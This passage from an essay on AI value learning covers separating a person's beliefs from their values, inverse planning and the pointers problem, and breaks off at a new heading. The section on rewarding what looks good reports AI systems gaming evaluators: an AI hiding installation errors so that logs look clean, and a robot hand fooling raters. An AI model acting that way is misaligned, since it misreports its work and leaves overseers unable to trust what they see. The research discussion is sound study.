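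Some of the rotated beliefs are also very odd. Suppose a traveller at a fork thinks two worlds equally likely. In the first, the left road has utility 1 and the right road −1. In the second, the left road has utility −1/2 and the right road 1/2. If the traveller gives each road probability 1/2 in either world, going left has expected utility 1/4 and going right −1/4. A rotation with c = −1/2 and d = 1 preserves the preference for going left. But under the rotated beliefs, the first world has probability 2/7 if the traveller goes left and 2/3 if the traveller goes right, as though the choice of road were evidence about which world this is.

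An observer could reject the rotated beliefs for that reason, by assuming that the traveller learns nothing about the world from their own choice. That assumption is sensible for most travellers, but it concerns their beliefs, and the observer can't infer it from their choices alone.

### When the value of a prize depends on the state

In Leonard Savage's better-known framework, states and consequences are separate, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Savage's theorem delivers a single probability function, but Karni (2008) shows in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that it solves the problem only by relying on a convention.

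Pick any positive weight γ(s) for each state s. Multiply the probability of each state by its weight, and divide the utility of every consequence in that state by the same weight:

P'(s) = P(s)γ(s) / G

U'(x, s) = U(x) / γ(s)

Here x is a consequence, and G is the average weight, Σ P(s)γ(s). Dividing by G makes the new probabilities total 1. Multiplying probability by utility cancels the weights, so the expected utility of every act is divided by G, and no preference between acts changes. However, a consequence may now have a different utility in different states.

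An investor who thinks a crash has a 10% chance, and for whom an extra dollar would be worth twice as much in a crash, makes the same small trades as an investor who values dollars equally in all conditions and thinks a crash has about an 18% chance. Traders routinely price derivatives with probabilities like the second investor's, which they call risk-neutral.

The disputed plan from earlier, worth −14 to the principal, shows how much probabilities and utilities can change without changing the plan's value. Let the weight be 4.5 if the plan would succeed and 0.125 if it would fail. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9. Dividing the utilities by them lowers the utility of success from 10 to about 2.2 and the utility of failure from −20 to −160. The plan is still worth −14, since 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 160 ≈ −14. So a principal who refuses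 the plan may think it will probably fail, or may think it will probably succeed but have an enormous dread of failure.

Savage gets unique probabilities by assuming that a constant act, which has the same consequence in every state, also has the same utility in every state. Karni objects that this assumption does not follow from Savage's axioms and that no choice could refute it. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane also examined the problem in a 1990 paper on state-dependent utilities.

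Currencies show how arbitrary the convention can be. Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and a principal who thinks these equally likely values dollars the same either way. An observer who describes the principal's bets in dollars, and treats a dollar as the constant prize, recovers a probability of 1/2 for each case. A second observer describes the same bets in euros and treats a euro as the constant prize. The principal seems to this observer twice as keen to win a euro in the two-dollar case, so the observer recovers a probability of 2/3 for that case and 1/3 for the other. Both observers can apply Savage's theorem correctly and predict every bet.

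The rotation in the table is a special case of reweighting, with weights of 1/2, 1 and 3/2. In Jeffrey's framework the weights must follow the utilities in this way, because the agent ranks all propositions, including ones they can't affect, and arbitrary weights would generally change that ranking. So Jeffrey's framework leaves less freedom than Savage's does without the convention. But much of the ranking that rules out other weights consists of preferences such as whether one would rather learn that it had rained in the night, which people rarely reveal through their choices.

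### Watching how the principal responds to evidence

A natural reply is that evidence changes beliefs but not values, so an assistant could compare the principal's choices before and after some news and attribute any change to beliefs.

This fails because rotated probabilities respond to evidence in exactly the right way too. When the agent conditions on E, the utility of A becomes U(A and E). Conditioning the rotated probabilities on E gives

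P'(A | E) = P(A | E) · (cU(A and E) + d) / (cU(E) + d)

The denominator cU(E) + d is positive and the same for every A, so the updated pairs are again rotations of each other, with a, b, c and d all divided by it. In the three-state example, once both people learn that the worst state is ruled out, the first gives the middle and best states probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, and the second gives them 2/5 and 3/5. "Middle or best" is still worth 3/2 to the first and 6/5 to the second. Both have updated by Bayes' rule without changing the utility of any state.

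Reweighted beliefs and values still lead to the same choices after new evidence. After the positive test described earlier, the principal who began at 0.2 favors the plan. The same likelihood ratio of 36 moves the principal who began at 0.9 to about 0.997, which makes the plan worth about +1.7, so both now want to go ahead. An assistant that watched this change of mind would learn how its principal responds to the test, but nothing about which of the two it was dealing with.

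Because P and Q update by the same rule and mix freely, Nesov treats the prior in his post as half of an agent's preferences, which makes choosing a prior part of the problem of formalizing values. One can resist this conclusion by finding something other than preferences that distinguishes P from Q.

### What does separate them

Utilities that are unbounded in both directions would rule out the rotation. If c is positive, cU + d is negative for any sufficiently bad proposition, and if c is negative, it is negative for any sufficiently good one. Probabilities cannot be negative, so c has to be 0. But c can still be positive if utilities are unbounded only above, or negative if they are unbounded only below.

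No finite record of choices could show that someone's utilities have no limit. But even wide limits restrict the rotation tightly. Suppose the principal's utilities average 0 and run from −1,000 to 1,000. Then c must lie between −1/1,000 and 1/1,000, and a rotation could move the plan's 0.2 chance of success only to about 0.195 or 0.205. A rotation could move it to 0.9 only if the principal could conceive of no prospect worse than about −20.9, which would make failure, at −20, almost the worst thing imaginable. For ordinary decisions, then, the rotation matters less than it first seems to. Limits on utility do not restrict reweighting in Savage's framework, where the weights can be any positive numbers.

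A prize that has the same value in every state tightly limits reweighting. If the principal thinks the plan has a 0.9 chance of success and dreads its failure, the weights above imply that a dollar is worth 36 times as much to the principal after failure as after success. An assistant that has good reason to think a dollar is worth about the same either way can offer a small side bet and infer the principal's probability from the odds the principal accepts. But the value of money often depends on the state. A homeowner may buy fire insurance even if they think a fire is unlikely, because money would be worth far more to them after one.

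Karni shows how an observer might find a constant-value prize without assuming one. Suppose someone can take out health insurance and go on a diet after seeing a cholesterol test. Normally a bad result makes the diet more attractive, because the person cares whether they have a heart attack. If the insurance paid exactly enough to make up for a heart attack, the result would no longer affect how much they wanted to diet. That payout identifies bets with the same utility in sickness and in health, and Karni derives a unique prior from them. The method requires actions that change the chances of the outcomes, and payouts that make up for the harm, which may not exist for a bad enough illness. It also assumes that test results change people's beliefs but not their tastes. Other descriptions of the same preferences exist, but they don't have the form Karni requires.

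In Bradley's *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), agents rank conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip is off", as well as plain propositions. The value of a set of such prospects covering every case depends directly on how likely each "if" is. Under some structural conditions, preferences over these prospects determine the agent's degrees of belief uniquely, and its degrees of desire uniquely apart from their scale. The data are again hard to get, because an assistant would need to know how its principal ranks a great many hypothetical arrangements.

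Asking would be much quicker. A principal who says "I think it will fail" gives the assistant information that the refusal did not. Speaking is also a choice, and people can have reasons not to say exactly what they believe, so the assistant must assume that the principal is sincere and uses "think" in the usual sense. These are mild assumptions among people who work together, and most of what anyone knows about other people's beliefs depends on them.

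Facts about how a mind works could also help separate beliefs from values. If observers could tell which of a person's internal states track the evidence and which set the person's goals, they could check each candidate pair of functions against that knowledge. Experiments that infer false beliefs from behaviour already make assumptions of this kind about what people can see and how they plan.

### Are beliefs anything more than a way of describing preferences?

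All of these remedies assume that there is a fact about the principal's beliefs to find. Some philosophers, whom Elliott calls constructivists in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, deny this. They take preferences as basic and treat probabilities as a convenient way to describe the pattern in those preferences. To a constructivist, the equally good descriptions of the principal who refuses the plan do not conflict, just as describing a table as 2 metres long does not conflict with describing it as 200 centimetres long.

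Realists, including Elliott, hold that credences, or degrees of belief, are psychological states that help to cause preferences. The shareholder from earlier, for example, wants to sell because of how they expect the price to change. On this view, the two accounts of the refusal are rival hypotheses about the principal's mental states, and at most one is right, even if the principal's choices never show which.

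But realists must also say when two sets of numbers describe the same mind, because some differences are plainly just notation. One could multiply every credence by 10, or replace each credence p with 10 to the power p and multiply where one used to add. Elliott argues that these describe the same psychology in a different format, much as one could measure lengths on a scale where joining two rods means multiplying their numbers instead of adding them. Elliott counts two theories as equivalent if one fixed rule translates the credences and another translates the utilities, so that credences and utilities remain independent causes of what the person prefers.

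Reweighting fails this test because a consequence's new utility depends on the state as well as on its old utility, so no fixed rule can convert old utilities into new ones. The rotation seems to fail for a similar reason. In the three-state example, an old probability of 1/3 becomes 1/6 in one state and 1/2 in another, depending on how good the state is. If Elliott is right, an assistant that confuses the original principal with a reweighted one has made a real mistake about that person.

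Other work supports the realist's refusal to start from preferences alone. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems, which turn preferences into probabilities and utilities, cannot justify the rules that credences should be probabilities and that people should maximise expected utility. Joyce (1999) proved a theorem in Bolker's style that takes belief, in the form of probability under a supposition, as one of its two starting points. This work does not show what an assistant's principal believes, but it gives reasons to count evidence other than choices.

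### Simplicity does not settle what people value either

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, would do little to separate P and U from their rotated versions, P' and U'. A program that computes P and U needs only a few more instructions and four constants to compute P' and U', so if the constants are short, both descriptions are about equally simple.

Simplicity fails much more badly once the person might be irrational, as Mindermann and Armstrong showed in the same paper that proved behaviour cannot be uniquely split into goals and planning. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, could ignore the reward altogether. One would hope to dismiss such explanations as contrived. But when Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates an explanation,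 the contrived ones turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person values doing anything else, and always picks the worst action available.

Every explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and each of these explanations contains almost nothing more. We cannot even use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite, because we can take any explanation that fits, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back. The new explanation fits just as well and is barely longer.

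These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that a sensible account of a person is longer than the contrived ones, and they argue for this informally. A sensible account has to describe human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation cannot supply, about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

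Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem assumes that the observer fully knows how the environment works but not how rational the person is, whereas the rotation assumes perfect rationality and leaves the person's beliefs open. All the rotated pairs recommend the same actions to an assistant, provided that it takes the probabilities and utilities from the same pair. But the explanations allowed by the theorem can recommend opposite actions to an assistant that wants to serve the person's goals better than the person does. If the assistant assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

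### What this means for the assistant

Value learning runs into trouble when the assistant takes U_H from one account of the principal but replaces P_H with P_A. The assistant gives the disputed plan a 0.9 probability of success. If it has concluded that the principal expects the plan to fail and assigns utilities of 10 to success and −20 to failure, it values the plan at +7 and goes ahead. If it has concluded that the principal expects success but dreads failure, with utilities of 2.2 and −160, it values the plan at −14. The principal's choices fit both accounts equally well, so with no other evidence, the assistant's decision would depend on how it happened to divide the principal's preference into a belief and a value.

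Policy alignment avoids this problem because it uses the principal's beliefs and values together. Under both accounts, the plan is worth −14 before the test and worth carrying out after a positive result. This is an advantage when the assistant has little evidence except the principal's choices. It disappears if the assistant learns beliefs and values separately under different assumptions, for instance by taking beliefs from conversation and values from a choice study that wrongly assumed money was equally valuable in every state.

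This ambiguity does not show that P_H is the right prior, because further evidence can resolve it. A principal can tell the assistant what they believe, and a few well-chosen bets can check it. If that evidence shows that the principal expects the plan to fail and has utilities of 10 and −20, value learning gives a definite answer again, and one still has to decide whether to trust P_A or P_H more.

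Even if beliefs and values are inseparable, that does not settle whether the assistant should adopt the principal's prior. The mathematics treats the prior and the utility function alike, so it is as consistent with the view that some apparent values are mistaken beliefs as with Nesov's view that a prior is half of preference. Someone who agrees with Nesov may feel that an assistant using P_A has overridden part of what the principal cares about. But the mathematics shows only that many pairs of priors and utility functions would reproduce the principal's refusal of the plan. If nine in ten such plans succeed, that refusal is expensive, and the number of pairs that reproduce it gives the assistant no reason to respect it.

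## Inferring what people want when they believe false things

Choices alone cannot separate P_H from U_H, but people routinely infer each other's beliefs and wishes by making assumptions about what others have seen and what they usually like. An assistant has to do the same under either rule. A policy-aligned assistant can copy preferences its principal has already expressed, but it needs a model of P_H to predict what the principal would want in a new situation, or after evidence that only the assistant has seen. A value learner doesn't act on P_H, but it must account for it to infer any values from the principal's behaviour.

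Suppose a principal refuses a plan because it puts the chance of success at 0.2, and it values success at +10 and failure at −20. Its assistant puts the chance at 0.9 and wrongly assumes that the principal agrees. Refusing the plan at those odds makes sense only if failure is more than nine times as bad as success is good, so the assistant infers that the principal values failure below −90. Later, another plan comes up with the same stakes, and both agree that its chance of success is 0.85. The plan is worth 8.5 − 3 = +5.5 to the principal, but the assistant values it below 8.5 − 13.5 = −5 and turns it down.

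### A walk to a closed restaurant

Someone walks to a noodle shop, finds it closed, and eats at a vegetarian cafe further on. An observer who records only where people eat would count this as evidence that the person likes the cafe best. Most of us would guess that the person wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Joint inference of preferences and beliefs can reach the same conclusion.

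The observer first lists the possible combinations of preference and belief and gives each a prior probability. Here, the person may prefer noodles or the cafe, and may think the shop is open or closed. Suppose the observer considers all four combinations equally likely. The observer then estimates how likely each kind of person is to set off for the shop. Someone who wants noodles and thinks the shop is open would probably go, say with probability 0.9. The others have no obvious reason to go, but people sometimes act unexpectedly, so each gets 0.1. The observer multiplies each prior by this probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

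| The person | Prior | Chance of walking to the shop | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants noodles, thinks the shop is open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| wants noodles, thinks it is closed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| wants the cafe, thinks the shop is open | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| wants the cafe, thinks it is closed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The observer is now 83% sure that the person prefers noodles and 83% sure that the person thought the shop was open. An observer who had assumed that the person knew about the closure would have learned nothing about whether the person prefers noodles, because the walk would then be equally unlikely whichever meal the person wanted.

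The result depends on the prior for beliefs as well as the prior for preferences. If the observer had started 90% sure that the person thought the shop was open, the probability that the person prefers noodles would have been 0.89, compared with 0.64 if the observer had started at 10%. So joint inference is still subject to the non-uniqueness results, and it gets an answer by adding assumptions about what people are likely to know.

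In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built an early version that also infers biases. Their simulated people walk around a small grid with two donut stores, a noodle shop and a vegetarian cafe. Each person has a utility for every restaurant and a prior over states of the world, such as which restaurants are open. They choose action a with probability proportional to exp(α · EU(a)), where EU(a) is the action's expected utility. They act at random if α is 0, and choose the action with the highest expected utility more reliably as α grows.

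Some of these people also discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. Someone like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow and yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. "Sophisticated" people foresee such reversals in themselves and "naive" people don't. Writing θ for all of a person's properties together, the model computes

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

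by going through a grid of possible values, with uniform priors on each property.

In one scene, a person reaches the cafe by a long route that avoids a donut store. If the person knows which restaurants are open, the detour suggests that they don't trust themselves to walk past the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed and the person may not know this, they may have been heading there. The model then assigns the noodle shop a high utility in hypotheses where the person firmly believes it is open, but the walk is no evidence about its utility in hypotheses where they think it is closed.

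Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 participants that the person in the scene had accurate knowledge, and showed them two earlier trips suggesting a preference for the cafe. These participants rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71 participants wrote their own explanations without knowing what the person knew. In this group, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, and the three most plausible types of explanation were the same for the model and the participants.

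In a third experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose a donut store twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person really preferred the cafe, and 54% of participants thought so. This is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so participants may have been evenly split. The share of people who give an answer also isn't the same as one observer's confidence in it. Nobody knows what a fictional walker really wanted, so the experiments compare the model with human guesses, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

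Later work follows the same steps. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) sets out a prior over goals, a rule for updating beliefs and a rule for choosing actions, then works backwards from observed actions to the goals and beliefs behind them. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with a given goal and belief would be to take each action. Programmers then don't have to write a planner for every setting, but the inference depends on what the language model has learned about people.

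A model of this kind can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person wants. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes this person values smoking will correctly predict that they smoke tomorrow. In a later forum post, Evans and a colleague discuss the general problem that machine learning is good at predicting what it observes but less helpful for inferring unobserved quantities correctly.

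*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person trades off two kinds of mistake, and finds that the trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. If a principal accepts plans with a 0.95 chance of success and refuses those with a 0.05 chance, failure could be anything from about a twentieth as bad as success is good to 19 times as bad. If the principal accepts at 0.7 and refuses at 0.6, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 2.3 times. An observer can calculate these ranges only from the probabilities the principal had in mind, so a mistake about P_H distorts the inferred U_H most when the decisions are close.

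### Rewarding what looks good

Most training relies on people's judgments of what an AI has done, and those judgments also depend on their beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but they sometimes gave positive feedback when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had succeeded.

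Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their AI sees everything, but the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. From it the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of events s took place. If G(s) is how good those events really are by the evaluator's own values, the evaluator rates the observation at

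Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

and tends to pick the higher-rated of two observations. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen the events themselves. Given enough comparisons, and observations that follow from events without any randomness, it trains the AI to maximise how good its behaviour looks.

In one of their examples, an AI installs software and can suppress the error messages. When the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI left the system alone or failed and hid the errors. Suppose leaving it alone is worth 0, a failure with visible errors −5, and a failure with hidden errors −6. An evaluator who thinks only one empty log in ten comes from a hidden failure rates an empty log at −0.6. Hiding a failure looks 4.4 better than showing it, although it is 1 worse. Suppressing errors doesn't change how a successful installation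 looks, so the AI loses nothing by always doing it. With these numbers, the evaluator rates hiding a failure below showing it only if they think more than five in six empty logs come from hidden failures.

If an evaluator is too suspicious and tends to assume that silence means the AI skipped a step, training can instead favour long, detailed logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a student who spends an hour-long meeting with an adviser on last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to discuss what to do next. A policy overjustifies if, compared with the best policy, evaluators underrate it by less on average but it performs worse. The failure that hides errors is deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the best one and evaluators overrate it by more.

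Lang and colleagues prove that if training settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, and the policy that really is best doesn't look best, then evaluators must overrate the trained policy more than the best one, underrate it less, or both. This is because how good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals the average amount by which evaluators overrate it minus the average amount by which they underrate it. The trained policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the trained policy. The problem disappears if evaluators know the AI's exact policy, know how the environment works and reason perfectly, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

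Training on approval differs from policy alignment, even though the evaluator's ratings also combine P_H and U_H. Demski's formula uses what the principal expects a policy to lead to, whereas the ratings depend on what the evaluator believes after seeing the log. Few people would expect a policy of hiding errors to serve them well, even if they would be pleased with the logs it produced, so a policy-aligned assistant that understood this wouldn't hide its errors.

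### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

An AI that knew what the evaluator believed could credit each rating to the believed events instead of the real ones. A high rating for the robot hand would then count in favour of grasping the ball. Lang and colleagues work out how much this correction can achieve if the AI knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. The evaluator's choices then determine G except for a constant, which never affects decisions, and any change to G that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. They call these changes the ambiguity.

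In some tasks there is no ambiguity and the AI can recover G, but the software example has plenty of ambiguity. Suppose an evaluator sees a successful installation, thinks it equally likely that the AI did or didn't suppress errors, and rates the result at 6. Both outcomes could be worth 6, or success with suppressed errors could be worth 12 and ordinary success 0. No comparison can distinguish these two possibilities, and an AI that settles on the second will suppress errors even if its model of the evaluator is perfect.

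Lang and colleagues tried the correction on two small installation tasks with simulated evaluators. In the four settings they report, standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, the corrected version kept hiding errors because of the ambiguity. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. The learner also had the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, which no developer will have for a real person. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in B lead to only small errors in G. But the multiplier in that guarantee grows as the observations come closer to leaving something ambiguous, so the errors in B may have to be very small to keep the errors in G small.

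People also probably don't form probabilities over entire sequences of events. Lang and Forré suppose instead that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. An outcome's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes it, and a rating is the same sum over the features the evaluator believes are present. If the AI knows the features and the beliefs, it can solve for the weights.

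In their illustration, a child called Alice rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. The first has rule-breaking and a moral lesson, the second has non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson, and the third has something scary and a moral lesson. The fourth has three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons. Solving the four equations in four unknowns gives weights of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Prior knowledge can replace some of the data. For example, if children's weights for scariness and moral lessons were always exact opposites, the third story would be unnecessary.

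The method can work even when the evaluator makes mistakes, as long as each feature that matters appears somewhere in the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose valid code is worth 3 and a security hole −10. The evaluator notices the hole in one program and rates it −7, but misses the hole in another and rates it 3. An AI that assumes the evaluator saw both holes averages the two ratings and concludes that a hole is worth −5, half the true figure. An AI that knows which hole the evaluator noticed gets −10. If the evaluator had missed both, the ratings would contain no information about holes, and a reward function that favours them would fit equally well. More precisely, Lang and Forré prove that the AI can recover the value of every outcome if each outcome's true features are a weighted combination of feature sets that the evaluator would believe in after some observation.

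No one can write down all the features a real person cares about. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features works if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true set could, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations as the features. To simulate what the evaluator would miss, a developer might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version saved earlier in training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and don't test it. A prompted model may write like a person who missed the security hole even though its internal representations still encode it.

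### Mistaken expectations about what comes next

Evaluators can see everything an AI did and still be wrong about where its actions will lead. This matters because developers often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. In clip A it takes one step to the left-hand edge of a grid, and in clip B it takes two steps the other way. Neither clip shows it reaching the treasure. Two people who want the same thing can therefore disagree about which clip is better. One who thinks the left is a dead end may prefer B, while one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A.

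A learner that assumes people judge only what the clip shows will misread a preference for B, because B costs more steps. Another method assumes that people judge how close each move comes to the best available one. If the grid doesn't wrap around, and the learner assumes everyone knows this, it will explain a preference for A by inferring that the person wants the robot at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by the rewards it contains plus the value the person expects from the state in which it ends:

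Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

Here r represents the person's goals, and false beliefs about the future can affect only V. They prove that if some r and V together account for all of a person's preferences between clips, then r alone ranks whole futures as the person does, even if the expectations behind V are wrong. The proof assumes that a reward function can express what the person wants, and that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, always using the same picture of how the world works and how the robot will behave.

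The separation is possible because rewards count throughout a clip and V counts only at the end. Two clips that end in the same place have the same V, so a choice between them depends only on r. This doesn't contradict the non-uniqueness results, because Marklund and Van Roy use richer data and stronger assumptions. A clip shows what happened as well as what the robot did, so the person can react to whether their goals were met.

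They tested the method in simulation on a grid of 25 squares. Two simulated people wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same goal from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to reduce the typical error in the rewards to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations influenced the choices more, and faster when the clips ended in the same square. The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment shows how much data the method needs under favourable conditions. If real people judged each move against the best one available and had false beliefs about the world, this method and the two alternatives would all wrongly attribute the effects of those beliefs to people's goals.

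A value learner can discard V and plan with r and its own beliefs. For a policy-aligned assistant, V is only indirect evidence about P_H, because it measures how well the person expects things to go from each state. The assistant still has to infer which beliefs would lead to those expectations.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which even slightly confusing what people want as a means with what they want for its own sake leads an AI to behave very badly by the true reward. A chess player may prefer positions in which the opponent has lost the queen, but only because this usually helps the player win. That preference combines a goal with a belief. An assistant that treats it as a goal may take the queen even when it can see that doing so loses the game.

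### How well current models infer beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others theory of mind, and have tested it in children since the 1980s with false-belief tasks. In a typical task, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the child must say what someone who has read only the label thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which GPT-4 solved about as many such tasks as six-year-olds do. The model did less well after small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent so that anyone could see the popcorn. Some researchers attribute many of these errors to a poor grasp of the physical world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. Errors about the physical world and errors about beliefs are equally harmful when an assistant relies on the answer, but they may need different remedies.

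GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer tests require more than answering a question about a story. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) asked models to plan and act so that another agent would come to believe something. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief was false as when it was true. At that ratio, a model that succeeded 90% of the time with true beliefs would succeed about 59% of the time with false ones. Human participants also found it significantly harder to create false beliefs. Creating a false belief is a different task from inferring one, but both require tracking a view of the world that differs from one's own.

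Tests of goal inference can make beliefs seem less important than they are. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trained a system to predict which of 24 places an agent was heading for, with separate components for the agent's beliefs and desires. Removing the desire component made the predictions much worse, especially early in the walk, while removing the belief component made almost no difference. But agents thought that at most five of the places were closed, so their beliefs seldom affected where they went. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could reasonably drop the belief component, and the system would then fail mainly with people who were mistaken.

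Results are more informative when researchers ask about a person's goals after that person's beliefs have changed. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combined a language model with the kind of joint inference described above, and tested the combined system on 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for an object. The system was more accurate overall than the other text-based models, and its advantage was clearest on questions about goals after a change in belief.

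*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) comes closest to measuring what an assistant would need. It uses household chores and calendar scheduling to test separately whether a model knows the state of the world, what each person has had the chance to see, what they therefore believe, what they should decide, and how to carry out the decision. The researchers can also give the model the correct beliefs and check whether it then plans well. In some cases, models inferred beliefs well but did not plan optimally.

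In tests of this kind, people hold false beliefs because they missed something, such as a colleague moving an object after they left the room. A model can infer these beliefs by tracking who saw what. The principal in the disputed plan has missed nothing, so the assistant would have to infer the principal's prior. A good score on these tests is little evidence that it can do that.

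## Values stated in terms of the principal's own picture of the world

The assistant and the principal assign different probabilities to the disputed plan's success, but they agree on what success would mean. The value-learning formula, Σ P_A(s | a) · U_H(s), depends on that agreement, because the outcomes s come from the assistant's model of the world and U_H has to assign a number to each of them. If the principal's values concern things that the assistant's model doesn't contain, the formula can't be evaluated, however accurate P_A is.

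John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's models of the world. A latent variable is a part of a model that helps explain observations but isn't observed directly. People infer nearly everything they care about, including trees, cars and each other's moods, from observations such as the light that reaches their eyes.

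Wentworth argues, partly by elimination, that the inputs to people's values are the objects and persons in their own models of the world, some of which may not exist. What people see and hear cannot be the input, because a smile can hide pain and because people care about strangers they will never meet. A complete physical description of the world cannot be the input either, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

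The pointers problem is the question of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. To the person, a latent variable feels like a pointer to a real thing. The concept "tree" points to a pattern that an alien could recognise, but "ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably point to nothing. So if Wentworth's assistant uses the human model, its predictions may be wrong, and if it uses a better model, the inputs to U_H may be missing.

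### Wanting something to be so

An assistant can go wrong by aiming at how things look to people, as the AI that hid its error messages did. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if a picture of a news broadcast shows mass graves, but overlooks a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news.

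Aiming at the real state of the world, rather than the principal's beliefs about it, assumes that the principal's values refer to something real. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and would feel cheated by an assistant that only persuaded them that the ghosts were happy. If there are no ghosts, the assistant can do no more than produce that belief.

Another remedy is to have people rank descriptions of the AI's possible actions, which comes close to policy alignment. Wentworth notes that this works only if people can foresee what the actions would do and the actions fit into their model. A premodern thinker had no concept into which genetic engineering would fit. A policy-aligned assistant serving that thinker would find no opinion about genetic engineering in P_H, and would have to rely on the thinker's views about how to treat unfamiliar ideas.

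### Depression without a hidden cause

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski develops the dilemma with an example about depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden cause of sleeplessness, fatigue, low mood and so on. Many psychologists think there is no such cause, only a set of conditions that reinforce one another.

The hidden cause makes the model simpler. With five conditions that a patient either has or lacks, a model that allows for every possible connection needs 31 numbers to fix the probability of each combination. A model with one hidden cause needs 11: one for how common depression is, and two for each condition. If the simpler model predicts about as well, there are good practical reasons to use it. But anyone who takes it literally also believes that whether a patient is depressed is a further fact, which could in principle differ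 between two patients with exactly the same conditions.

Demski asks us to imagine people who want to eliminate depression but cannot grasp the detailed picture, and an AI that understands all the linked conditions but has no variable for depression. The two models can lead to different treatments. In the human model, depression causes the five conditions and they don't affect one another, so curing a patient's insomnia leaves the depression untouched. In the AI's model, the conditions reinforce one another, so better sleep may relieve the rest. An assistant that plans with the human model would pass over the sleep treatment. If it plans with its own model, it can predict the treatment's effects, but nothing in that model counts as getting rid of depression. It could instead try to convince people that depression has been cured, a goal Demski warns against.

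### A morality built on ghosts

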